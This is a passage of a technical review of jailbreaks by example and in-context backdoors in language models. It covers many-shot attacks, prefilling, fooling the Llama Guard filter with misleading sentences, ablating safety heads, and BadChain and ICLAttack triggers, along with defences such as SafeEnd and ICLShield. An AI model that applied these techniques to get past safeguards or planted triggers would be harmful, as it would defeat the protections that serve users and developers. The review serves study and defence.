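Meta has made the strongest claim for this kind of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe examples. Meta says this effectively neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, was safer and refused fewer harmless requests than one unnamed competitor. It was much safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless requests. The benchmarks are internal to Meta, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

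Independent results partly support Meta. In the neutral-instruction tests by Kim and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stopped refusing only somewhere between 256 and 512 harmful exchanges, so the defence seems to have failed just beyond the length it was built for. However, 512 exchanges also nearly filled the context window, and a full window weakened refusal in their other tests too. The protection also didn't extend to other bad behaviour. Ackerman and Panickssery started from a model in the same family, and 48 examples were enough to make it insult users almost every time.

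In the May 2025 system card (the safety report accompanying a release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that many-shot prompts got Claude Opus 4 to act on about 25% of requests for harmful advice. The rate was almost identical for two earlier models, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic took the evaluation from the original many-shot study but did not give the number of examples, so the 25% can't be placed on the power law. It called the vulnerability concerning, but said its safeguards against the most dangerous misuse don't depend on the model's own behaviour.

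More recent cards describe a related attack called prefilling, in which an API user writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that prefilling a general phrase of agreement made almost no difference to recent models, while prefilling specific harmful text sometimes produced a few more harmful words before the model refused. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model did slightly worse on prefilling than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Progress against prefilling may not carry over to many-shot attacks, because they supply complete fabricated answers to earlier questions rather than the start of the current answer.

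### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set can make a defence look better than it is, because real attackers change their prompts when the first version fails. *Rapid Response* (2024) gives a small example. It used Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to spot harmful input, to screen prompts before they reached the target model. Plain many-shot prompts never got through, since the harmful text in them is easy to detect. When each message also included a sentence that misled the filter about the message's safety, the attack worked again. The filter was vulnerable because, as a language model, it tended to follow instructions in the text it was checking.

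Attackers can also get around training by rewriting the examples. Polyakov and Kuznetsov cite an early study in which ten harmful exchanges raised the attack success rate on Vicuna, an open chat model, from 1% to 87%. Their own abstract exercise worked on GPT-5.4, where plain exchanges with the same content had failed. They conclude from this that developers have hardened frontier models against plain lists of examples but not against other ways of framing the task.

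Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on fake labels, anticipating one way attackers might adapt. But all of their attacks were dialogues full of bad behaviour, and they did not combine them with other jailbreaks. Their fine-tuned model has therefore not been exposed to an abstract exercise, or to the repeated harmless exchange that weakened refusal in larger Llama models. Kim and colleagues suggested that safety research may need to consider how models process repeated content, which training on varied harmful examples doesn't address.

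### What knowledge of the model's internals contributed

Fine-tuning on attacks, stripping tags and adding warnings all came from looking at the prompt and the output. None of the defences that worked in these studies came from studying induction heads or any other circuit. Anil and colleagues used their toy model to explain the power law, not to design a defence.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop the attack by changing the model's activations. They reasoned that it might fail if the model could tell its own words from words a user had falsely attributed to it. In earlier work they had found a direction in the residual stream linked to whether a model recognises text as its own. They added this vector to the activations during attacks, and also tried vectors calculated from the difference between user and assistant text. At every layer and strength they tried, the vectors either had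 no effect or disrupted normal in-context learning along with the jailbreak.

They next added the vectors during fine-tuning, hoping the model would learn what the vectors meant. This never reliably beat fine-tuning alone. They also trained the model to use the vectors to identify which random tokens "belonged" to the assistant. The model learned that task perfectly, but was no better at refusing many-shot attacks afterwards.

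In another variation, the researchers trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies as well as the final refusal, expecting this to help it distinguish real speakers from fake ones. This was very effective at flattening the slopes, but they abandoned it as too dangerous because it also trained the model to produce harmful answers.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* adds one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt. The example is meant to counteract a drift that had been measured in the model's internal representations as harmful examples accumulated.

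## What changes inside the model during a jailbreak by example

Researchers have offered two accounts of what goes wrong inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds. In the first, the model's representation of a harmful request drifts until it resembles that of a harmless one. In the second, attention heads that continue the text outweigh heads that support refusal. Only the first account comes from experiments with many-shot prompts.

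### The drift

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* measured the drift in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers kept the harmful request fixed, put between 1 and 16 examples of compliance before it, and recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. They plotted each vector on two axes, which they chose by applying principal component analysis to the vectors for harmful and harmless requests shown on their own. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so a point's position mostly reflects which kind of request the vector resembles.

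After one example, the points lay among the harmful requests. They moved steadily towards the harmless ones as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and by 16 they were all on the harmless side. The researchers concluded that each example shifts a request's point slightly in the same direction, and that the model stops refusing once the point reaches the harmless side.

Crossing over can't be enough to make a model comply, though. Qwen's representations had already crossed by 16 examples, but in the same study's test of longer prompts, it gave harmful answers only 22% of the time after 32.

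The plot also lacks an important control. A request at the end of a long dialogue may look different from a standalone request whatever the dialogue contains, and the axes came only from standalone requests. Putting 16 harmless exchanges before the same request would show how much of the drift comes from harmful content. This comparison is especially worth running because Kim and colleagues found that harmless exchanges and placeholder Latin can also weaken refusal.

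### Reading examples as a kind of training

The researchers explain the drift as temporary fine-tuning. If an attacker could train the model on $N$ harmful examples, one step of gradient descent would change its weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L_i ,$$

where $L_i$ is the NLL of the harmful answer in example $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The claim is that reading the same examples in the context has a similar effect on the model's activations, although its stored weights stay the same.

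Part of the argument is an algebraic identity. In simplified form, let $a$ be the attention output that an MLP block would receive without the examples, $\Delta a$ the change that the examples make to it, and $W$ the block's first weight matrix. Then

$$W(a+\Delta a)=\left(W+\frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a .$$

With examples in the prompt, the transformer block produces the same output as it would with no examples and a slightly different weight matrix. This equivalence holds for any context, even lorem ipsum. It doesn't involve a training loss, so it can't show that harmful examples change the effective weights in the direction that training on them would.

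The study gets that direction by assuming it. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the representation of request $x$. The researchers define the representation after $N$ examples as the one the model would have after a small gradient step on those examples, and expand it to first order:

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\eta\,J(x)\,\bar g,\qquad \bar g=\frac{1}{N}\left(g_1+\dots+g_N\right).$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of $L_i$, and $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $Z$ with respect to the weights. The expansion needs $Z$ to vary smoothly with the weights and the step size $\eta$ to be small enough that higher-order terms don't matter. Those assumptions are ordinary, but the expansion also makes a much bigger one, that the context acts like a gradient step. It only works out what would follow if this equivalence were true, although the researchers say it proves the equivalence. They are more careful in their limitations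 section, where they call the theory an approximation.

The factor of $1/N$ is also a problem, because it turns the sum into an average. If every example pushes the representation by the same amount, the average push after 16 examples is the same as after one. The formula therefore doesn't produce the growing drift it is supposed to explain, unless $\eta$ grows with the number of examples. The averaging head in Anil and colleagues' toy model has the same property, apart from the effects of noise and the attention sink.

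### One refusal after the request

If harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of refusal should act like a step of safety training and counteract them. The researchers based a defence, SafeEnd, on this theory. It adds one exchange after the user's request, in which someone asks how to get round security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The exchange is the same for every model and attack.

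The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B with the refusal in different places. Crescendo is an attack that starts with an innocent conversation and gradually escalates it. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the answers.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
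| No refusal added | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Among the attack's examples | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| After the request | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without SafeEnd, many-shot attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only about 10% of the time, and SafeEnd cut this to between 4% and 5%. Another defence, which inserts ten safety examples into the prompt, only lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench for Llama from 63.5% to 55.0%.

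Llama still answered school maths questions when the SafeEnd defence added another exchange after them, since its score barely changed, from 78.1% to 77.8%. It refused 9.2% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 9.0% without the defence. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples.

### The theory doesn't explain why it works

According to the study, the refusal pulls the representation of the harmful request back to where the model would refuse it. The researchers write the total shift as

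$$\Delta Z(x)\approx\Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

In the kind of transformer they tested, the second term must be exactly zero at every token of the request. No position receives information from later text, so the model computes the same vectors for the request whether or not a refusal follows it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how this restriction affects training models to resist prefilling. Some of the methods tested compared the model's internal states on the request with and without the attacker's text. Because that text came after the request, the states were identical and the comparison gave no training signal. Two such methods left the attack's effect on Llama-3.1-8B at 50% and 46%, close to the original 52%. A method that trained on the model's output predictions reduced it to zero.

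A refusal at the start of the prompt can change the representation of the request, because the request comes later and can attend to the refusal. If the study's explanation is right, a refusal should therefore help more at the start than later in the prompt. The placement results were the reverse, and a refusal at the start barely helped.

The theory might still hold if applied to the last token before the answer, which does come after the added refusal. But two problems would remain. A first-order sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the refusal should work about equally well anywhere in the prompt. A single refusal should also become less effective as harmful examples are added. The harmful side of the sum grows eightfold between 32 and 256 examples, yet attacks on the defended Llama never succeeded more than about 4% of the time.

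The researchers argue that an explicit refusal produces a much larger gradient than a harmful example does, but they didn't measure the gradients. A push strong enough to outweigh 256 harmful examples might also be expected to make the model refuse many harmless requests, which contain no attack to cancel it out. The model didn't refuse many of them, which is evidence against the argument but isn't conclusive, because the formula allows the size of the push to depend on the request.

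Recency is a simpler explanation. The refusal is the last thing in the context before the model answers, and attacks succeeded less often the later the refusal appeared. Recency would also fit the earlier result on Claude 2.0, where warnings that included a reminder after the prompt worked far better than refusals at the start.

Copying may also contribute. The questions in the study's attack examples all begin with the same phrase, as does the question in the added exchange. A model that continues the most recent matching exchange would therefore copy the refusal. Copying can't fully explain the effect, because SafeEnd also stopped Crescendo, which doesn't rely on a list of matching examples. Putting a harmless exchange, or unrelated text of the same length, in the same position would help separate these possibilities. The study doesn't report either test or the model's activations with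 SafeEnd in place.

### How far to trust the 4.2%

The study's main table lists undefended rates of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen in attacks with 32 examples. In the study's scaling test, however, Llama peaks at 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen rises from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. The table probably shows each model's peak rate rather than its rate at 32 examples.

For Qwen, this means that SafeEnd's benefit at 32 examples is a drop from 22.0% to at most 3.5%, which is still large but much smaller than the drop in the table. The placement test is also labeled as using 32 examples. If its 58.0% really comes from 32 examples and the 63.5% doesn't, the small benefit of a refusal at the start might not exist. The gap between 58.0% and 4.2% doesn't depend on the disputed baseline.

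Attacks on Llama peaked at 64 examples, which the drift account also doesn't easily explain. If the pushes keep adding up, the attack should keep getting stronger. Ma and colleagues also saw a decline on this model between 64 and 128 examples.

The researchers tested SafeEnd against four existing attacks but none designed to defeat it, and they call for "more adaptive adversaries" in their limitations section. The closest to an adaptive attack was PANDAS, Ma and colleagues' improved many-shot attack, because its examples include an assistant that first refuses and then gives in. SafeEnd cut the success rate of PANDAS against Llama on HarmBench from 68.0% to 4.5%. But PANDAS came first, so its designers weren't trying to get past a refusal that the defender adds at the end. SafeEnd's added exchange is public and never changes, so a real attacker could practise against it.

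Crescendo and X-Teaming, another multi-turn attack, had a 0% success rate against SafeEnd in all 16 combinations of attack, model and test set. Without SafeEnd, their success rates ranged from 36% to 100%. Results that uniform are unusual for a jailbreak defence and would be worth replicating independently.

### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in individual attention heads. They used a form of prefilling without examples, in which the prompt contains a harmful request and the opening words of a compliant answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B usually refuse when those words are inside the user's message. When the words come just after the marker that ends that message, they become the start of the model's own answer, and the model is much more likely to continue them.

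To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on both versions of the prompt, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured the change in the next-token prediction. Their score for a head is

$$\Delta=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refuse}}\,\|\,P_{\text{jailbreak}})-D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refuse}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They interpret a high score as a sign that patching the head moves the jailbroken model back towards refusal. That only makes sense if the copied output goes from the refusing run into the jailbreak run. The paper describes the opposite direction, in which the heads that matter least would get the highest scores. This looks like a mistake in the description, and the ablations that followed test the heads directly.

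Across 100 prompts, most heads in Llama-2 made little difference, and those that stood out were mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers then ablated the ten highest-scoring heads. They called a head a safety head if ablating it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if ablating it made the attack succeed less often. They also multiplied the heads' outputs by five. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent on three sets of harmful requests.

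| Change to Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads ablated | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Three continuation heads ablated | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Three random heads ablated | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Three safety heads multiplied by five | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Three continuation heads multiplied by five | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |

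Since the labels come from ablation, the direction of the ablation results follows partly from the definition. The comparison with random heads is more informative, as is the finding that amplifying the heads has the opposite effect to removing them. The attack kept at least 70% of its original success rate without the three continuation heads, so they contribute to the jailbreak, but most of it must come from somewhere else. Multiplying a head's output by five also puts the model in a state it would rarely or never reach on its own. GPT-4 judged only the first 32 tokens of each answer, so the test wouldn't detect when a model began to comply and then stopped.

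Safety heads don't do the same job in every model. The researchers asked the models whether each request was harmful, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. Zeroing the safety heads' output reduced Llama-2's correct "yes" answers on harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, which suggests that the heads help it recognise harm. Zeroing them in Qwen made no difference. Amplifying Qwen's safety heads fivefold reduced its correct answers from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because it began refusing to answer the question.

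Deng and colleagues also turned their finding into a defence. At each step, the model calculates its logits three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. The defence combines them as

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{continuation}}).$$

On Llama-2, this defense cut the attack's success rate from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. Applying the same method to random heads cut it only to 24% and 53%, so the choice of heads mattered. Ordinary safety fine-tuning cut it to 8% and 10%, but did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. Training a copy of the model to imitate the defended one gave the best balance and also removed the need for three calculations per token.

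Unlike SafeEnd, this defence follows fairly directly from the experiments behind it. But those experiments use a prefilled answer, and Deng and colleagues leave other kinds of jailbreak to future work. They also don't report whether their continuation heads are induction heads. A head can help a model continue an answer without copying anything from its context, so finding out would require measuring prefix matching and copying.

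### Signs of harm that survive the attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that a model keeps much of the information that a request is harmful even when an attack succeeds, although the drift account could suggest that this information is lost. They started from the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and calculated how much each attention head adds along it.

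Successful attacks suppressed one group of attention heads, most of them in the early layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Another group, mainly in the middle layers, responded more strongly than it did to the request alone. Suppressing a few of the early heads made both models comply with most requests they would normally refuse, while suppressing random heads had much less effect.

The researchers also measured the average size of the middle-layer heads' contributions along the refusal direction. During successful attacks, it was still 56% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. These averages ignore sign, so they count a push away from refusal the same as a push towards it.

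A detector built on the same idea gives better evidence that useful information survives. It reads the model's internal activations to decide whether a request is harmful. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, it scored 0.907 out of 1 with Qwen-7B. The model's own refusals, used as a detector, scored 0.483.

This is consistent with the drift plot. Two axes capture only a small part of a vector with thousands of dimensions, so a request can move to the harmless side of the plot while other directions still mark it as harmful. It is harder to say whether that happens in many-shot attacks, because Yin and colleagues included many-shot prompts among several types of attack but didn't report them separately. Out of roughly 10,000 attempts, they had only 378 successful attacks on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 to analyse.

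### What ablating a head can miss

Gautam and colleagues studied jailbreaks that surround a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play scenario. The surrounding text drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. A change in attention during an attack therefore need not be what makes the attack work, which is a reason for caution about Ma and colleagues' attention measurements. Ablation is the most direct test of whether an attention head matters, but its results are easy to misread.

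They then ablated the top-ranked heads, which greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests and left answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged. Halving or doubling the heads' outputs had weak and inconsistent effects.

Both results could be true, because a head can matter a great deal even when a moderate change to it has no visible effect. Suppose the first token of a compliant answer has a logit 3 higher than the first token of a refusal, and one head supplies 4 of that difference. Ablating the head puts the refusal ahead by 1. Halving its output leaves the compliant answer ahead by 1, so a model that always picks the most probable token would still comply.

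More precise scaling can also work better than ablation. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied a jailbreak that rephrases a harmful request in the past tense. Ablating the heads they had linked to it lowered its success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across four models, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. They then trained a separate scaling factor for each component of those heads' outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate from 42% to 13%, while ablation reduced it only to 29%. Ablation removes a head's entire output, which can contain information that helps refusal as well as information that hurts it.

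An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that a head is unimportant either, because an attack can change what the head contributes instead of removing it. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing the heads most focused on safety instructions left almost every refusal intact, while redirecting attention in the same layers weakened refusal in two of three models. Suppose that refusal leads compliance by 3 and one head contributes 1 of that. Without the head, refusal still leads by 2. If an attack redirects the head's attention so that it contributes −3, compliance leads by 1.

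Neither these studies nor the earlier many-shot studies ablated induction heads during a many-shot attack. Such a test would rank heads by prefix matching, ablate the top ones while the examples are in the context, and compare the result with ablating random heads and function-vector heads. It would also need to measure how often the ablated model refuses the same requests without examples, in case the ablation itself affects refusal. If Yin and Steinhardt's results carry over, function-vector heads should matter more when the final request is new and there is no answer to copy. Researchers have already run similar ablations on prompts with wrong labels, where the model can copy the wrong answer from the context.

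## False and poisoned examples in few-shot prompts

Many applications put a few solved examples before each question to show the model the task. If the examples are wrong, the model can pick up the error too. These prompts rarely ask for anything a model would refuse, so unlike prompts with harmful examples, they show the context's influence on the model without a competing tendency to refuse.

Wrong labels can get into a prompt by accident, for instance when a programmer pastes buggy code into a coding assistant. An attacker can also plant a trigger deliberately, by editing some of the examples so that a chosen phrase in a later question produces a chosen answer, while other questions get normal answers. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) considers attacks by a dishonest prompt-writing service or by someone who intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. *ICLShield* (Ren,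 Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds shared prompt templates and agent systems, where users may not control the examples. An attacker could also plant a trigger by writing to a database from which an application retrieves its examples.

An attacker needs access to the model itself to put a backdoor in its weights. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models so that a trigger word forced a particular label. In a 6-billion-parameter model, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time with each of 12 prompt formats not used in training. Changing the examples therefore does not reliably remove such a backdoor, but 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed it.

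### Where correct and false examples part

The most detailed study of wrong labels is *Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They gave 11 open models up to 40 labelled examples from 14 text classification datasets. In the false prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by marking every positive review negative and every negative review positive. With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when only half the labels were swapped.

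On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often with 40 examples as with none. It was therefore following the examples, not just making more random errors.

To see where this happens, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream after an earlier layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell=W_U\cdot\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

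Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last token after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces logits. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer.

Accuracy in the early layers was about the same with correct and false examples. It began to diverge between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, and somewhere between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and declined with false ones. On all but one dataset, when the examples were false, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking".

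They then set either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in the late layers to zero. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | False examples, full model | Late heads off | Late MLPs off | Correct examples, full model | Late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

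The late heads clearly cause much of the damage in GPT-J, but switching them off didn't help at all in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. The main test of individual heads was on GPT-J, where the effect was strongest.

### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues were looking for heads that attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and make the model repeat them. They scored each head by

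$$\text{PM}=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}A(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i\neq c}A(x,y_i),$$

where $A(x,y_i)$ is the attention from the final question $x$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$, $c$ and $c_i$ are the true classes of the question and the example, and $K$ is the number of labels. A head gets a high score if, at the word "beet", it attends to the labels after "garlic" and "kale" and ignores the label after "hockey". This extends the usual prefix-matching score from identical tokens to items of the same kind.

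The researchers computed the scores on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, to zero. This narrowed the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while zeroing five random heads barely narrowed it. The average excludes the toy dataset, so the heads seem to do something fairly general.

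Reducing a 28-point gap by 38.9% leaves about 17 points. Switching off every head after layer 16 left roughly the same gap, so these five heads may account for most of the late heads' contribution to it.

Accuracy with correct examples fell by 1.3 points on average, which explains only a small part of the 11-point reduction in the gap. The drop was larger on some tasks, reaching 6 points on Ethos, a hate speech dataset. The benefit was also smaller when errors were less consistent, at 31% for random labels and 15% when half the labels were wrong. Real mistakes in a prompt are probably closer to the half-wrong case.

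The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output to check that the heads promote what they attend to. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of about zero for random heads. The method rescales the output first, so the 6.5 is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

One objection is that the model has only learned new names for the classes, which would be a success. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film review task. With false examples, early layers still gave better-than-chance answers for the meaningful labels but not for the letters, so the ordinary meaning of the labels affects the result. This doesn't settle what the model should do, because a prompt with consistently swapped labels looks the same whether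 the user made a mistake or wants the labels swapped.

### Heads that carry a rule

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how this ability can be useful. They gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. All six models learned to add one to the correct sum, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 did so almost perfectly after eight examples. They left out any test whose answer had already appeared in the examples, so the models couldn't succeed by copying it.

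Ye and colleagues traced the behaviour in Gemma 2 9B to a circuit that resembles ordinary induction. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", the model prepares the answer 2, but the next token is 3. Previous-token heads seem to pass on this mismatch. At the final equals sign, what they call function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and add the "plus one" rule to the residual stream. Each head supplies a piece of the rule. For a sum of $x$, for example, one head mainly raises the logit of $x+1$ and another lowers that of $x$.

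The researchers then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs the same heads produce for ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

That appears to fix the problem of false examples, but it also keeps the model from learning a new rule when the user wants it to. The same six heads contributed to the model's performance on a letter-shifting cipher, addition in base 8, and a multiple-choice test in which every answer moves one letter along. The multiple-choice test closely resembles Halawi and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels, where each class takes the name of another. Neither team tested whether its heads overlap with the other's, so it is unknown whether removing false induction heads would prevent a model from learning new rules. The average loss of 1.3 points doesn't show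 whether it would, because it was measured on tasks in which the correct labels are the familiar ones.

Function induction heads also seem to be different from the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt compared with induction heads. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in layers 29 to 31, while earlier researchers had found function-vector heads before layer 20. To stop a model from learning false rules, a defender might therefore have to remove several kinds of head, and would lose more useful learning with each.

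### Triggers in correctly labelled examples

An attacker can plant a trigger in a prompt without mislabeling any of the examples. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLAttack, in which the attacker adds an innocuous sentence to some of the negative film reviews in the prompt and leaves their labels alone. When a positive review ends with the same sentence, the model classifies it as negative. A second version uses the wording of the prompt template as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to change the user's question.

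The attack succeeded 95% of the time on average across three datasets against Meta's OPT models, released in 2022. On film reviews, it still succeeded 81% to 87% of the time against Falcon 180B, the largest model tested. Accuracy on clean questions usually changed by no more than a few percentage points.

One of the three datasets, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets called OLID, adds little to that evidence. Its published percentages fit a test set of 858 tweets, 239 of them offensive. A model that always answered "not offensive" would score 72.1% on such a test, and if that is the attacker's target label, it would also have an attack success rate of 100%. OPT 1.3B scored 72.1% before any attack. The paper's main claim doesn't depend on OLID, because the average attack success rate for the OPT models in its main comparison is still about 95% without it.

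On OPT 6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the trigger at the end of each review, 36.2% at the start and 19.8% in random places. An attention head that matches the last few tokens before the label, as an induction head might, could explain the difference, but Zhao and colleagues did not look inside the models.

BadChain applies the idea to prompts that show the model how to reason step by step. Xiang and colleagues added a trigger to some of the example questions and an extra step to their solutions. The step multiplied the answer by 2.1 in maths problems and moved it to the next letter in multiple-choice questions. It then appeared in 97.0% of GPT-4's responses to questions with the trigger, 87.1% of PaLM 2's, 85.1% of GPT-3.5's and 76.6% of Llama 2's. Earlier attacks, which added the trigger and the wrong answer without a step connecting them, succeeded at most 18.3% of the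 time. Two defences that shuffled the examples' contents were largely ineffective.

It is easier for a model to repeat the extra step than to reach the answer the attacker wants. When Ren and colleagues ran BadChain on Llama 2 7B with school maths problems, 86% of responses contained the step but only 8% ended in the intended number, presumably because the model got many of the sums wrong even without the attack. A more capable model carries out the false step correctly, which makes it more vulnerable.

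Both attacks look like copying, because ICLAttack makes the model output a label that is already in the prompt, and BadChain makes it output a reasoning step that appears there almost word for word. But neither team ablated any heads, so the role of induction heads or false induction heads in these attacks is untested.

### ICLShield

Ren and colleagues proposed a theory of these attacks and a defence based on it. Their "dual-learning hypothesis" is that a model given poisoned examples learns two rules at once, the real task $\theta_1$ and the attack $\theta_2$, and mixes their predictions:

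$$P(y\mid S,x)=P(y\mid x,\theta_1)\,P(\theta_1\mid S,x)+P(y\mid x,\theta_2)\,P(\theta_2\mid S,x).$$

$S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the question. Under some further assumptions, the probability that the attack succeeds is at most $1/(1+R)$, where $R$ is the ratio of the model's belief in the task to its belief in the attack, given the examples. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples,

$$R=\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\cdot a^{m}\cdot b^{n}.$$

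Here $a$ is the probability of a poisoned example's label under the task rule divided by its probability under the attack rule, and $b$ is the same ratio for a clean example. If the two rules start out equally likely, with $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2$, then four examples of each kind give an $R$ of about 0.2 and a bound of 84%. Adding six clean examples raises $R$ to about 12.6 and lowers the bound to 7%.

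A backdoor's rule is to answer normally unless the trigger appears, so clean examples fit it as well as they fit the real task. This makes $b$ equal to 1, so extra clean examples don't help. ICLAttack creates a similar problem for $a$, because its poisoned examples have correct labels, which the task rule also predicts. Taken literally, the theory gives little reason to expect ICLAttack to work.

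Examples separate the two rules when they contain the trigger but have a correct label other than the attacker's target. Kandpal and colleagues found that adding the trigger to correctly labelled examples weakened even a backdoor in the weights. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so ICLShield chooses half of its extra examples for their similarity to the poisoned prompt and half because the model already labels them correctly with high confidence. Clean examples chosen at random also helped, but much less.

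The table shows some of the results against ICLAttack, in percent.

| Model and task | Attack success, undefended | With ICLShield | Clean accuracy, undefended | With ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, film reviews | 99.8 | 30.4 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| OPT 66B, film reviews | 100.0 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, news topics | 20.4 | 9.3 | 69.1 | 51.9 |
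| GPT-4o, film reviews | 7.2 | 3.9 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

ICLShield cut attack success on open models by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for each of two older defences that try to remove or disrupt the trigger. It also lowered clean accuracy on OPT 66B and on news topics enough to rule it out for some uses. Against BadChain on school maths, Llama 3 8B with ICLShield still produced the extra step 64% of the time, down from 98%.

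ICLShield helped closed models less than the reported figures suggest. Ren and colleagues report an average reduction of 46% on film reviews both for four open models and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the figure for the open models is in percentage points and the figure for the GPT models is relative. The GPT models had little need for the defence, since the attack succeeded only 7% of the time without it, and ICLShield lowered that by about 3 points. ICLShield also requires a trusted set of labelled examples, which a developer could use to replace the suspect prompt altogether.

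### A wrong opinion takes another route

A user can also put a false answer into the context by stating it as an opinion. Models often agree with it, which researchers call sycophancy. Ye and colleagues suggested that sycophancy might work like function induction. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a mechanism that looks quite different.

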